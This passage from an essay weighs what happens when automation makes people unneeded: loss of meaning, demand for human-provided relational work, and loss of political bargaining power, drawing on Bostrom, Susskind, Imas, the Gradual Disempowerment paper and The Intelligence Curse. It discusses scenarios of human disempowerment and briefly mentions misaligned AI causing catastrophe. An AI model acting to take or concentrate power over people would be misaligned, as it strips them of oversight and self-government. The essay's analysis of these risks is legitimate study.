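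Suppose the nurse had planned to run every morning for her heart, learn Portuguese, and look after her grandson on Thursdays. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept and an AI could write Portuguese into her brain overnight. Her grandson might also do better with an AI nanny. Arena Magazine describes Bostrom's case of a child who would be better off with one that responded well to his feelings and was "flawed in all the right ways". Bostrom finds that people do many things partly for the results, even when they believe they do them for their own sake. The nurse might still enjoy running, but she could no longer tell herself that it was helping her heart.

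In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. People get up because they have rent to pay and teeth to brush. Without such necessities, he says, it might seem that "there is nothing that we are needed for".

Nobody can rewrite a brain overnight, and perhaps nobody ever will. The ward could close without any such technology. Hammerton expects many readers to consider the problem a low priority, though he reports Bostrom's defence that extreme conditions can reveal what people's values consist of. That defence seems reasonable, because a purpose that would survive even in this extreme world would also survive in the milder one where the nurse merely has no job.

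Bostrom is fairly optimistic about a life without necessary work. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, then adds the contemplation of beauty and truth, and "artificial purpose", which means setting oneself a goal and ruling out short cuts, as golfers do. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that such a life would lack meaning on one leading theory, that of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Redundant people would produce nothing of value. Bostrom asks why it should not be enough to love and appreciate the good, which people in his utopia could do better than anyone can now. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against rival theories. Loving and appreciating the good might well give the nurse a meaningful life, but, like the symphony, it would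 not make anyone need her.

Bostrom suggests that people could still give one another purposes. Suppose A wants B to have what he wants, and B wants A to do something herself. Then A has a real purpose that no machine can fulfil for her, because B would not get what he wanted if a machine did it. Bostrom admits that the example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a family tradition may die out if robots perform it. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, even if the speech is good. In The Independent's account of his book, Bostrom also includes caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand.

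The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in *Book Review*, finds some of this "gimmicky". His example is a person who pledges to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save from sadness. He thinks rituals and promises to the dead are better examples, because a grandmother doesn't make a last request just to keep her grandchildren busy. He is less sure than Bostrom that sport would survive. He asks why anyone would watch a weightlifter if a computer could predict from her genes and training exactly how much she would lift.

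Alexander is right about the Everest pledge. A friend who makes herself miserable so that the nurse will have something to do does give the nurse a duty, but her behavior is worrying. The wedding speech is different because the nurse's daughter wants her to speak as her mother, and would want this even if the nurse had plenty to do. In one way the daughter needs the nurse more than the hospital ever did, since the hospital could have hired someone else.

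Of all the replies, this one and the one about affective care come closest to replacing what the nurse has lost. Both depend on people continuing to care who does things for them, which could change.

Greenberg has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI. She told him that she doesn't feel this way about all her friends, and he wonders whether she will prefer the AI to him next year. Bostrom suspects that the preference for human company may be limited to people who grew up with no alternative, and he is not sure whether losing it would be bad.

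Family and friends also give fewer people a way to be needed than jobs do. The nurse has a daughter and a grandson, but one of her colleagues on the night shift lived alone and had no close relatives. For thirty years, he had somewhere to be at nine in the evening because patients needed him. They needed him as long as he turned up and was good at the job, whether or not he was lovable or lucky in his family.

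## The case that people would still be wanted for some work

Customers sometimes pay for the person as well as the result, and some economists think this would leave plenty of work for people even after machines could do everything better. The nurse's colleague on the night shift, for example, might keep his job if enough patients wanted a person with them at night that the hospital had to keep one on staff.

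The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain in that situation and finds three limits to automation. The first is comparative advantage. Even machines that are better at everything may be best used on only some tasks, which leaves work for people, though perhaps at very low wages. The second is moral, since people may believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, however well a machine would make them. The third is preference, since customers like some things better when a person does them.

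People can prefer human work even when a machine would do it just as well. A diner might rather eat a chef's food even if a robot's tastes the same. Better robots wouldn't prove her wrong, though she might change her mind. If she instead claimed that no robot will ever cook as well as a chef, she would be making a kind of forecast that has a poor record.

### Why people might prefer a person

Susskind separates the outcome of a task from the process, meaning how it is done and who does it. People can care about the process for aesthetic reasons. Visitors admire the Sistine Chapel ceiling partly because a man painted it, and some customers feel the same way about a hand-tailored suit. People can also value achievement, and enjoy watching someone do what hardly anyone else can. Another reason is empathy. Even if a robot controls a dying woman's pain perfectly, she may still want somebody to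 understand what she is going through.

The best evidence about achievement comes from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments and their sponsors would survive once the best player was a machine. He put his hopes in "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team, because such teams could then beat a computer playing alone. That advantage did not last, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and then played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing one.

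Human chess has done very well even though computers play better. In 2022, the New York Times reported that the game had not been so popular since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, is sceptical about the future of human work in general, but it accepts that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots.

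Kasparov was wrong to worry about chess, but that is little reassurance for people in other occupations. Chess fans lose nothing by watching players who are weaker than computers, because they want to see two people try to beat each other, whereas a patient who chooses a weaker diagnostician may die as a result. Very few of the millions of people who play chess also make a living from playing.

Empathy could protect more jobs, but Susskind warns that people overestimate how many. Many customers who once dealt face to face with cashiers, accountants and financial advisers now use automated checkouts, tax software and robo-advisers. They wanted to pay, file their taxes or invest, and dealing with a person was only a means to that. Susskind also distinguishes understanding what someone feels, which machines can already do well, from feeling it with them, where he sees no progress. On his account,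 the safe jobs are those in which customers want someone to share their feelings. These probably include hospice nursing, but may exclude much of the work that professionals say needs a personal touch.

### Imas's relational sector

A few hospices and chess tournaments would not employ many people. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that the demand for human work could be far larger. Alex Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. He expects growth in what he calls the *relational sector*, which consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He includes art and craft but also nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality. His argument has four steps:

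1. AI lowers the price of goods when buyers don't care who made them.
2. Lower prices raise real incomes, because the same money buys more.
3. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on goods and services with a human element.
4. Businesses that sell these cannot replace their staff without spoiling the product, so the extra spending creates jobs.

The third step is a claim about *income elasticity*, which measures how strongly demand for something responds to income when prices stay the same:

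income elasticity = percentage change in demand ÷ percentage change in income.

If a family's income rises by 10% and it buys 2% more groceries and 15% more restaurant meals, its income elasticity is 0.2 for groceries and 1.5 for restaurant meals. Anything with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of the budget as the family gets richer. Imas thinks relational goods have elasticities well above 1.

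His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Economists call this shift of spending and workers between sectors *structural change*. One explanation is that services are hard to automate, so they become relatively expensive and take up more of people's spending. Imas relies instead on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which estimates that income effects account for over 75% of past structural change and price effects for only about a quarter. On that estimate, people bought more services mainly because they were richer and wanted them.

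Household budgets fit this pattern. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

None of this proves that the buyers wanted a human. Until recently, a family that wanted its daughter to do better at maths had to hire a human tutor, so we can't tell from its spending whether it wanted a human or just better marks. The same problem affects the example that opens the essay. Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that better seating, ceramic cups and baristas' handwritten notes had persuaded more customers to stay, but only the notes require a person.

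Imas accepts that the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, may fall. He claims only that it will not fall to zero. He also thinks the argument works best for rich countries. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making commodities for rich ones, and if machines took over that production, their people might not have the rising incomes that the second step requires. This is a large exception, because most of the world's people live outside the rich countries.

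### What the experiments measured

Imas also argues that demand for what the relational sector provides would not level off as demand for food did, because people desire what others want and cannot get. He thinks this desire is hard to satisfy however rich everyone becomes, because it depends on comparison.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with a custom T-shirt. They paid 118 laboratory participants $15 each for another task and asked them to write down the most they would pay for the shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid more bought the shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding less than it was worth to them. In some sessions everyone could bid, while in others the experimenter first rolled a die in front of the group and barred some people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50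 when everyone could bid and $5 among those still allowed to bid when others were barred.

This is the result behind the essay's statement that willingness to pay "roughly doubled". The average bid rose less, by nearly 50%. In a later study, 100 online participants bid for an art print under both conditions, and the median bid rose from $4 to $6. The essay appears to be describing this study when it says the median nearly doubled again, but the increase was 50%.

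Imas and Madarász also varied what bidders knew about the other people. When bidders knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 as the number who might be shut out went from one to three. When they knew the others wanted it less, exclusion made no significant difference. Bidders seem to have been paying partly because someone else who wanted the print would have to go without it.

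These studies are about scarcity and would have worked just as well with a shirt designed by a machine. The link to AI comes from newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Neither figure is the premium that buyers pay for human work. Imas explains the difference by saying that AI art feels reproducible however few copies exist. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. In both accounts human-made prints gain more from exclusivity, but the accounts differ on whether AI-made prints gain anything. The more AI-made prints gain, the less this kind of value depends on a human.

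Other researchers have studied whether people mind that AI made something. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI-generated songs, but their preferences shifted once they learned AI had made them. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports a bias against art labelled as AI-made, even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. According to Columbia Business School, however, people did not value a piece more highly when there was no mention of AI. This suggests that human artists gain from the comparison with AI, but only while buyers can trust the label.

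People may also exaggerate their loyalty to human work. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment with 654 participants that compared opinions of a story with willingness to pay for it. Stuff (2025) reports that people spent no less time reading when the story was labelled as AI-written, although almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI's work. The researchers concluded that what people say about human-made art may be a poor guide to what they will pay for it.

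Most of the jobs in question have little to do with art. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in areas such as education, care and hospitality. The desire for exclusivity may well explain why someone buys a print, but it is a weak reason to expect many nursing jobs, because patients don't usually enjoy being nursed more when others have no nurse. Those jobs would have to depend on patients wanting empathy, and Imas told Patel that people do have an intrinsic preference for empathy and connection, apart from scarcity.

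He also said economists lack the data to test this. They would need to ask people how much they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and how much for the same service with a person doing one task. His example is a doctor whose software handles everything except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. If patients would pay more to keep the doctor for that, the doctor's job belongs in the relational sector. He accepts that his argument fails if too few people would pay more, across too few jobs.

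### Whether the preference would last

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. He thinks enough computing power could make up for whatever the machine lacked, though it might cost too much to be practical.

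He is surely right about the sick child, whose parents want a cure. But they could accept the machine's treatment and still want a nurse to sit with their son while he had it. Therapy is less clear, because it may matter to some patients that another person has listened to them without being shocked. Restrepo himself thinks people might keep some work, such as arts, crafts and hospitality, which an economy could leave to them without slowing its growth.

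Susskind similarly concedes that people's preference for a human is probably not absolute, and that a large enough improvement in the result could outweigh it. Tastes may also turn towards machines. He suggests that listeners might one day value a piece of music because an AI composed it, astonished that one system could draw on the whole of human experience. As Bostrom suspected, the preference for human company may be strongest in people who grew up without an alternative.

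Even people who still value work done by humans may give it less of their time. In the Forethought essay, Trammell points out that people give up more by spending an evening at the theatre as the other ways to spend it improve. People already spend more in total on films than on live theatre. He expects that passengers who prefer driverless taxis would not go back to a human driver even if the ride were free.

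Trammell's best objection is that richer people may spend their money on goods that nobody has invented yet. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would then spend their money on singers. A thousand years later, people are vastly richer but spend almost none of their income on singers, mostly because people kept inventing other things to buy, such as cars and telephones. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, but that nobody could have used this to predict what a richer society would buy.

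This is a serious problem for the third step. A comparison of rich and poor households in 2022 covers only goods that existed then, and advanced AI would presumably invent new ones faster than people ever have. Imas conceded to Patel that if new machine-made goods arrive fast enough, the labour share could go to zero. But a tiny share of a very large economy can still be a lot of work. There are surely more professional singers now than in the year 1000, so people could still be wanted for some work even as it becomes a smaller share of the economy.

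### Being wanted as a mark of status

If machines could give everyone perfect shoes, shoes would no longer impress anybody, and the rich might instead show their rank by how much of other people's time they could command. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a "status games economy", in which buyers pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods "precisely because they cannot scale". In the Forethought essay, Trammell doubts that this would support human work for long. Rich people can also compete by owning companies and sports teams, or by being richer than one another, and people who compete in these ways will tend to end up with more of the wealth.

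Some work of this kind would be hard to find meaningful. A footman who stands beside an automatic door earns a wage and perhaps has the company of other staff, but his employer wants him because he is expensive, and would lose interest if every house on the street had a footman. A cellist who plays at the same man's parties is more likely to find her work meaningful. Even if he hired her to outdo his neighbours, she needed twenty years of practice to play as she does, and some of the guests may be listening. Of the goods that Gheaus and Herzog describe, she keeps excellence whatever her employer's motives are, but recognition is more doubtful if he admires her fee rather than her playing.

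Social contribution suffers most, because if a buyer enjoys a coat because other people want it and can't have it, the tailor has pleased him partly at their expense. Imas and Madarász themselves connect the taste for exclusion with discrimination and with opposition to redistribution. Workers whose wages depended on that taste would have an interest in preserving it.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that it is a "category error" to treat lost wages as evidence of lost human worth. For the same reason, people should be wary of treating a high price for human attention as evidence of human worth. A high price would show that somebody was willing to pay for the attention, but the job could still be humiliating.

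Imas's doctor, who tells patients the diagnosis her software has made, has a better claim to a meaningful role. She seems similar to a doctor on full pay who reads out and signs a machine's findings, but her patients want her there for a reason unrelated to rank. Breaking bad news well takes skill, and a frightened patient may be worse off getting it from a screen. Some doctors would still feel they had lost the part of medicine they trained for, though others might say that helping patients through bad news was always the part that mattered.

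Relational work would suit some people much better than others. Imas says that people don't need to be Picasso to work in the relational sector, but their involvement has to make a product feel "made for someone, by someone". The man on the night shift might not meet even that standard. He was good at watching patients and giving them the right drugs, so he could be shy and a little gruff and still keep his job, but not if patients were paying for his company.

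## The case that people who are not needed would lose political power

The man on the night shift also had a kind of power, even if he never used it. If he and his colleagues had gone on strike, the hospital would have had to negotiate, because patients could have died without them. Once machines watch the patients, the ward will run as usual even if all the staff stay home for a month.

Some writers fear that the same could happen to whole populations. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need them as staff and customers. People have used this need to press for higher wages, schools and the vote. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," the computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in January 2026. Under full automation, nobody in power would need people in these ways, even if the machines worked perfectly and did whatever their owners asked.

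### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud, 2025) distinguishes two things that keep large institutions working in people's interest. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people to function, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. The paper argues that AI could weaken both in the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

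Companies make what workers want to buy because workers have wages to spend. If AI does the work, wages shrink and more of the spending comes from companies and their owners. A builder who once put up flats for nurses may earn more by building data centres. Companies also let AI decide what to make and where to invest, because a company that waits for a person to decide may lose business.

A government depends on its people for income tax, soldiers and officials. If it can tax AI companies instead, and machines can guard its borders and run its offices, it can withstand a general strike. Elections may well continue, but politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law, and voters would struggle to follow any of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical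 future in which elections still take place and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Nobody has observed a government that works this way.

Culture means the ideas, stories and habits that people pick up from one another. Until now people have made nearly all of it, and a group whose ideas stopped it from working or feeding itself tended to lose out to other groups. That check disappears if a group can prosper without its members' work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that criticises much of the paper, describes this as one of the paper's best points. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and could learn to hold their attention whether or not this was good for them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble would start with culture, because people get the values they use to govern the economy and the state from it. It cites social media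 algorithms as proof that this is already happening, although researchers disagree about how much those algorithms have changed anyone's politics.

People often use their influence in the economy, politics or culture to repair damage in one of the others. If employers pay badly, workers can vote for a minimum wage, and if the government ignores them, they can strike or try to change public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all three kinds of influence could fail together. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, the government would hesitate to restrain them, and the companies would have plenty of money for lobbying. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that heavy investment in AI has already increased the industry's interest in "regulatory capture", which means gaining control of the rules that govern it. People who spend much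 of their free time talking to the companies' products may also come to see human control as old-fashioned, and vote for politicians who want to hand over more of it to AI.

The same connections could also work in people's favour. Voters could tax AI early, and the money would help them keep their influence over companies and culture. The paper makes a good case that the three areas affect one another, but this doesn't show whether people would keep or lose their influence.

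### States that live on oil and minerals

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a country that gets most of its income from AI with a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. The rulers of an oil state need only enough workers to get the oil to the port, and gain little by educating everyone else. Many such countries have grown slowly and stayed poor, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because AI, unlike oil, would not run out or need people to manage it.

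They also answer economists who expect plenty of relational work. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools.

*The Intelligence Curse* draws on a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, leaving young children there about twelve times as likely to die as those in Oman.

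Neither ruler depended on taxing his people's work, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats build welfare states when they have reason to fear a revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine accept this but do not find it reassuring. A ruler who gave way under threat can change his mind once the threat passes, and a government with advanced AI could detect a plot early and send drones against an uprising.

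The comparison is easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens "live in abject poverty". That claim is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Comparing Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo is less helpful. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions, noting that it had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

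Congo has been through terrible wars, and its $24 trillion in minerals is still in the ground, where it provides no income for its rulers. By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Congo about a third from mining, so dependence on resources cannot explain the difference between them. Norway is a good example of a democracy managing a windfall well, but its government still needs its people, since most of its revenue comes from other sources and most Norwegian adults have jobs.

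Larger studies partly support the idea that institutions matter. Drago and Laine cite one by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Princeton University describes a model in which regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse. But in the same model, a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push a healthy, diversified region into a dependence that is hard to escape.

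Researchers dispute whether oil causes autocracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, count many hundreds of books and articles that link the two, but Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and did not find that they became more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources. In oil states, some rulers who do not need their people's work neglect them terribly, but others do not.

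### Whether redistribution would survive

Barnett and colleagues, who want full automation as soon as possible, think people would keep their share. Developed countries spent less than 10% of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes in the early twentieth century, and now spend 15 to 35%. Much of this money goes to people who do not work. The rich would presumably have liked to abolish progressive taxes long ago, and that they have not suggests they have less political power than people think. Full automation would also make social spending easier to afford. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

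The calculation shows that a fully automated society could afford to support everyone. Few of the pessimists deny this, but they doubt that society would choose to. The rise in social spending is evidence that it would, although that rise came in a century when governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If people won the welfare state by bargaining, we would expect to see the same rise.

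*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a model of that bargain. An elite decides how much to share, and everyone else decides whether to revolt. The elite does best by sharing just enough that

value of accepting the offer = value of revolting.

Nobody revolts in this model, but the threat of revolt determines how much people get. If the model is right, the fact that peaceful countries still have redistribution doesn't show that the rich are weak or that threats don't matter. If surveillance and armed drones made revolt hopeless, the elite could offer less.

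The model also explains why people want rights as well as money. An elite cannot credibly promise to keep paying once the threat against it has passed, so people try to turn its promises into institutions such as the vote and constitutional rights to welfare. The paper cites evidence that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when revolution seemed more likely. It mentions Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

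Pensioners' share of public money is hard to explain if elites share only what they must. Pensioners cannot strike and few would revolt, yet they receive a large part of social spending in rich countries. But they vote, and younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So people can stop being economically useful without losing public support, at least while they can vote and everyone else expects to join them.

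### Who holds rights in Qatar

Barnett and colleagues suggest that after full automation, all human beings could live as Qatari citizens do now, with machines doing the work that migrants do there. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, while most government benefits are available only to citizens. Citizens can retire as early as 50, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month.

Qatar counts against the simplest version of the political argument. The country needs its migrants' labour far more than its citizens', yet migrants have no claim to most of the benefits that citizens receive. Being needed as a group is little use to people who have no way to act together. An employer who loses one migrant can hire another, and migrants cannot vote.

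But Qatar is also a rentier state. Gas pays for much of what its citizens receive, and they cannot vote out their hereditary emir. They live well because their rulers have chosen to share the income with a fairly small number of people. The Omanis were in much the same position when they did well under a sultan who wanted to keep them content. Qatar is therefore weak evidence about what a democracy would do for hundreds of millions of people.

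The comparison also leaves open who would count as a citizen. Barnett and colleagues say only that the risk of destitution seems small for citizens of high-income democracies. A garment worker in Dhaka who loses her job to a machine owned in California has no vote in the United States, where the machine's owner is taxed. Her position would be closer to that of a migrant whom Qatar has sent home.

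### Leicht on bargaining power without labour

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, takes a position between the two sides. He calls the view that democracy and welfare are a coating over hard bargaining power the "thin veneer", and he calls Mechanize's view that people will share once there is enough to go round "deep utopia". He himself argues for a "thick veneer", in which laws and habits would keep redistribution going for some time after full automation. They would slowly wear away, though, and by then people would have no way to restore them.

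Leicht thinks taxpayers support welfare partly because they work too and can imagine losing their own jobs. If a few owners did everything that mattered and the rest lived on transfers, the owners might pity the others at first and later call them freeloaders. The others would have nothing to withhold. They could not threaten a boycott, because the money they spent would have come from the owners' taxes. Leicht doubts that giving everyone a share of computing power would help, since a government with nothing to fear from these people could take their shares away.

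Duvenaud expects that many people on a basic income would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay more would be their only way to get richer. They would also be more financially vulnerable than workers. A plumber who loses her savings can still earn money by repairing boilers, but someone who lives entirely on a government payment has no other way to make money if the government cuts it.

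Leicht's example of generosity ending is the American government's cuts to USAID, its foreign aid agency. The sums were small for such a rich country, and the reported benefits were large. But the people who lost the aid had never been able to vote in American elections, so the cuts are better evidence of what would happen to the garment worker in Dhaka than to a pensioner in Ohio. Leicht himself notes, in the optimists' favour, that redistribution kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technical and ordinary people became less of a military threat.

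Leicht's view seems the most plausible of the three, but it is the hardest to test. If redistribution survived for twenty years after full automation, the optimists would say they had been right, but Leicht could still argue that it would eventually end.

### Whether everyone would lose power, and whether people would resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. If machines earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why these owners would be few. Labour is spread fairly evenly because each person has one brain and cannot acquire more, but capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI is even more concentrated.

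According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. The essay therefore expects power to end up in a few human hands, unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it does not pursue what people want from it. It guesses that all humans losing power without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

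Owners and rulers can also lose control while keeping their titles. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king does not decide what it collects. This is a limited precedent for a gradual, peaceful loss of control, because the crown lost that power only after a civil war and the execution of a king. Someone with no shares and no influential friends would be about as powerless if forty billionaires kept control as if no one did.

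A different objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual disempowerment describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, where every feedback makes things worse and none provokes mass protest. He points out that people act on what they expect AI to do, so serious conflict could come well before full automation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

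*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, predicts a backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment, and a two-point loss would have changed the 2024 result. The essay calls its threshold arbitrary and notes that the estimates come from periods when jobs and growth mostly rose and fell together. Voters who lost their jobs during a boom might be angrier and, according to the essay, might stop the boom altogether.

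It also argues that AI companies are unlikely to prevent this by offering a new social contract in advance. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week and a public wealth fund, but Americans got the New Deal while strikes and mass movements were putting politicians under pressure.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would give up power quietly. But the strikers of the 1930s had leverage because they could shut down factories that needed their labor. People who are losing their jobs still have strong leverage while the economy needs many of them. Their grandchildren would have much less, because they may never have had jobs to walk out of.

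So the timing of any response matters a great deal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, but Leicht fears that slow decay would give few clear warnings until it was too late. The cautious course is to secure taxes and rights while people still have bargaining power, which is why *Position* recommends passing an AI tax early.

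### What follows for particular jobs

A job gives people bargaining power only if somebody powerful would suffer when they stopped doing it, so the argument doesn't show that governments should keep machines out of any particular job. Doctors who only read out and sign a machine's findings might have little bargaining power, because the hospital might treat its patients faster if they went on strike. Their salaries would in effect be a welfare benefit, which a government willing to cut other benefits could also cut.

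Leicht would keep people in roles that are still vital, and would require a human in the loop only where the human adds something. He thinks jobs in which customers insist on a person could give workers real bargaining power, unlike jobs that exist to pass on welfare payments. The nurse might have such power if her patients refused to go without her and they or their government could still pay. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on the use of AI mostly stopgaps. A country that kept people in jobs AI could do faster and more cheaply would be under pressure from countries that did not.

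The argument is strongest for a few jobs in which a person can refuse an order. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials to falsify the count and soldiers to clear the streets, and some of them may refuse. Machines that obeyed every instruction would remove this obstacle, even if they were accurate and cheap. This is a reason to keep people in parts of the army, the police and the civil service, but it doesn't apply to accountants or bus drivers.

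Most people would have to rely on other protections, such as a vote that can remove a government, courts that enforce their claims, and their own property. Most pensioners in rich democracies have no job, yet few would want to trade places with migrant workers in Qatar, whose labor the country could not do without.

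## The case that some decisions belong to people even if machines decide better

The argument for keeping soldiers who can refuse an order is that something terrible might happen without them. Similarly, people defend human checks on medical AI because a doctor may catch the machine's mistakes. Both arguments are about outcomes, so they depend on facts that could change. If a machine became so accurate that doctors' corrections did more harm than good, this argument for having them check its work would fail.

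Other arguments are about process. According to them, a person ought to make certain decisions even if a machine would make them better. Susskind calls this the moral limit to automation and distinguishes it from preference. A diner who wants a human chef doesn't object to other people eating food cooked by a robot, but someone who objects to machines sentencing criminals usually thinks that no court should use one, even for defendants who don't mind.

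Sentencing is a good test of these arguments. Suppose a man has pleaded guilty to burglary, and the court has an AI that sentences better than any judge in the country. The people it sentences reoffend less, and it treats similar cases alike. "Better" is harder to define here than in medicine, because people disagree about whether a sentence should deter, reform or give the offender what he deserves. Even if everyone agreed on a standard and the machine met it, there would still be four arguments for keeping the human judge.

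### Whether a machine can make a moral judgment

Some philosophers, following Kant, hold that people can make moral judgments because they are rational beings, and that a machine can only imitate this. To sentence a burglar who frightened an old woman in her own home, a court has to decide how wrong his act was. A judge can understand why it was wrong. On this view, a machine can produce the same sentence and reasons as the judge without understanding anything, much as a company's software can automatically send a perfectly worded apology when nobody is sorry.

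One argument for having a person sentence a burglar, even if a machine would give him the same number of months, is that punishment is supposed to condemn. A £200 fine costs the same as a £200 fee, but only the fine expresses disapproval. If a machine cannot disapprove of anything, its sentence confines the burglar without condemning him. Still, speed cameras already fine people with very little human judgment, and few drivers object to the lack of personal condemnation. The argument seems to matter more when the punishment is heavier and the rules leave more to judgment.

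The argument also depends on whether machines can really reason about right and wrong. Kant wrote about rational beings in general, so his view would give no obvious ground for excluding an AI that could do so from these decisions. Nobody has a reliable test for this ability.

The argument applies to driving only in the rare emergency where a driver must choose whom to endanger. It doesn't apply to diagnosis, because whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour is a question of fact. Whether and how to treat the tumour can be a moral question, but that choice usually belongs to the patient.

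### Who answers for a harmful decision

A second argument is that somebody must be answerable when a decision does harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why machines can make this difficult. People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person could have roughly foreseen it and had some control over it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. A manufacturer who fits a lift with too thin a cable should have known it could fall, and a caretaker who skips an inspection is at fault if the lift falls as a result.

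Matthias argued that machines that learn are different because their behaviour comes from experience as well as a programmer's instructions, and it can keep changing while they are in use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what such a machine will do. If it harms someone, there may be nobody who had enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible, which is called a *responsibility gap*. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

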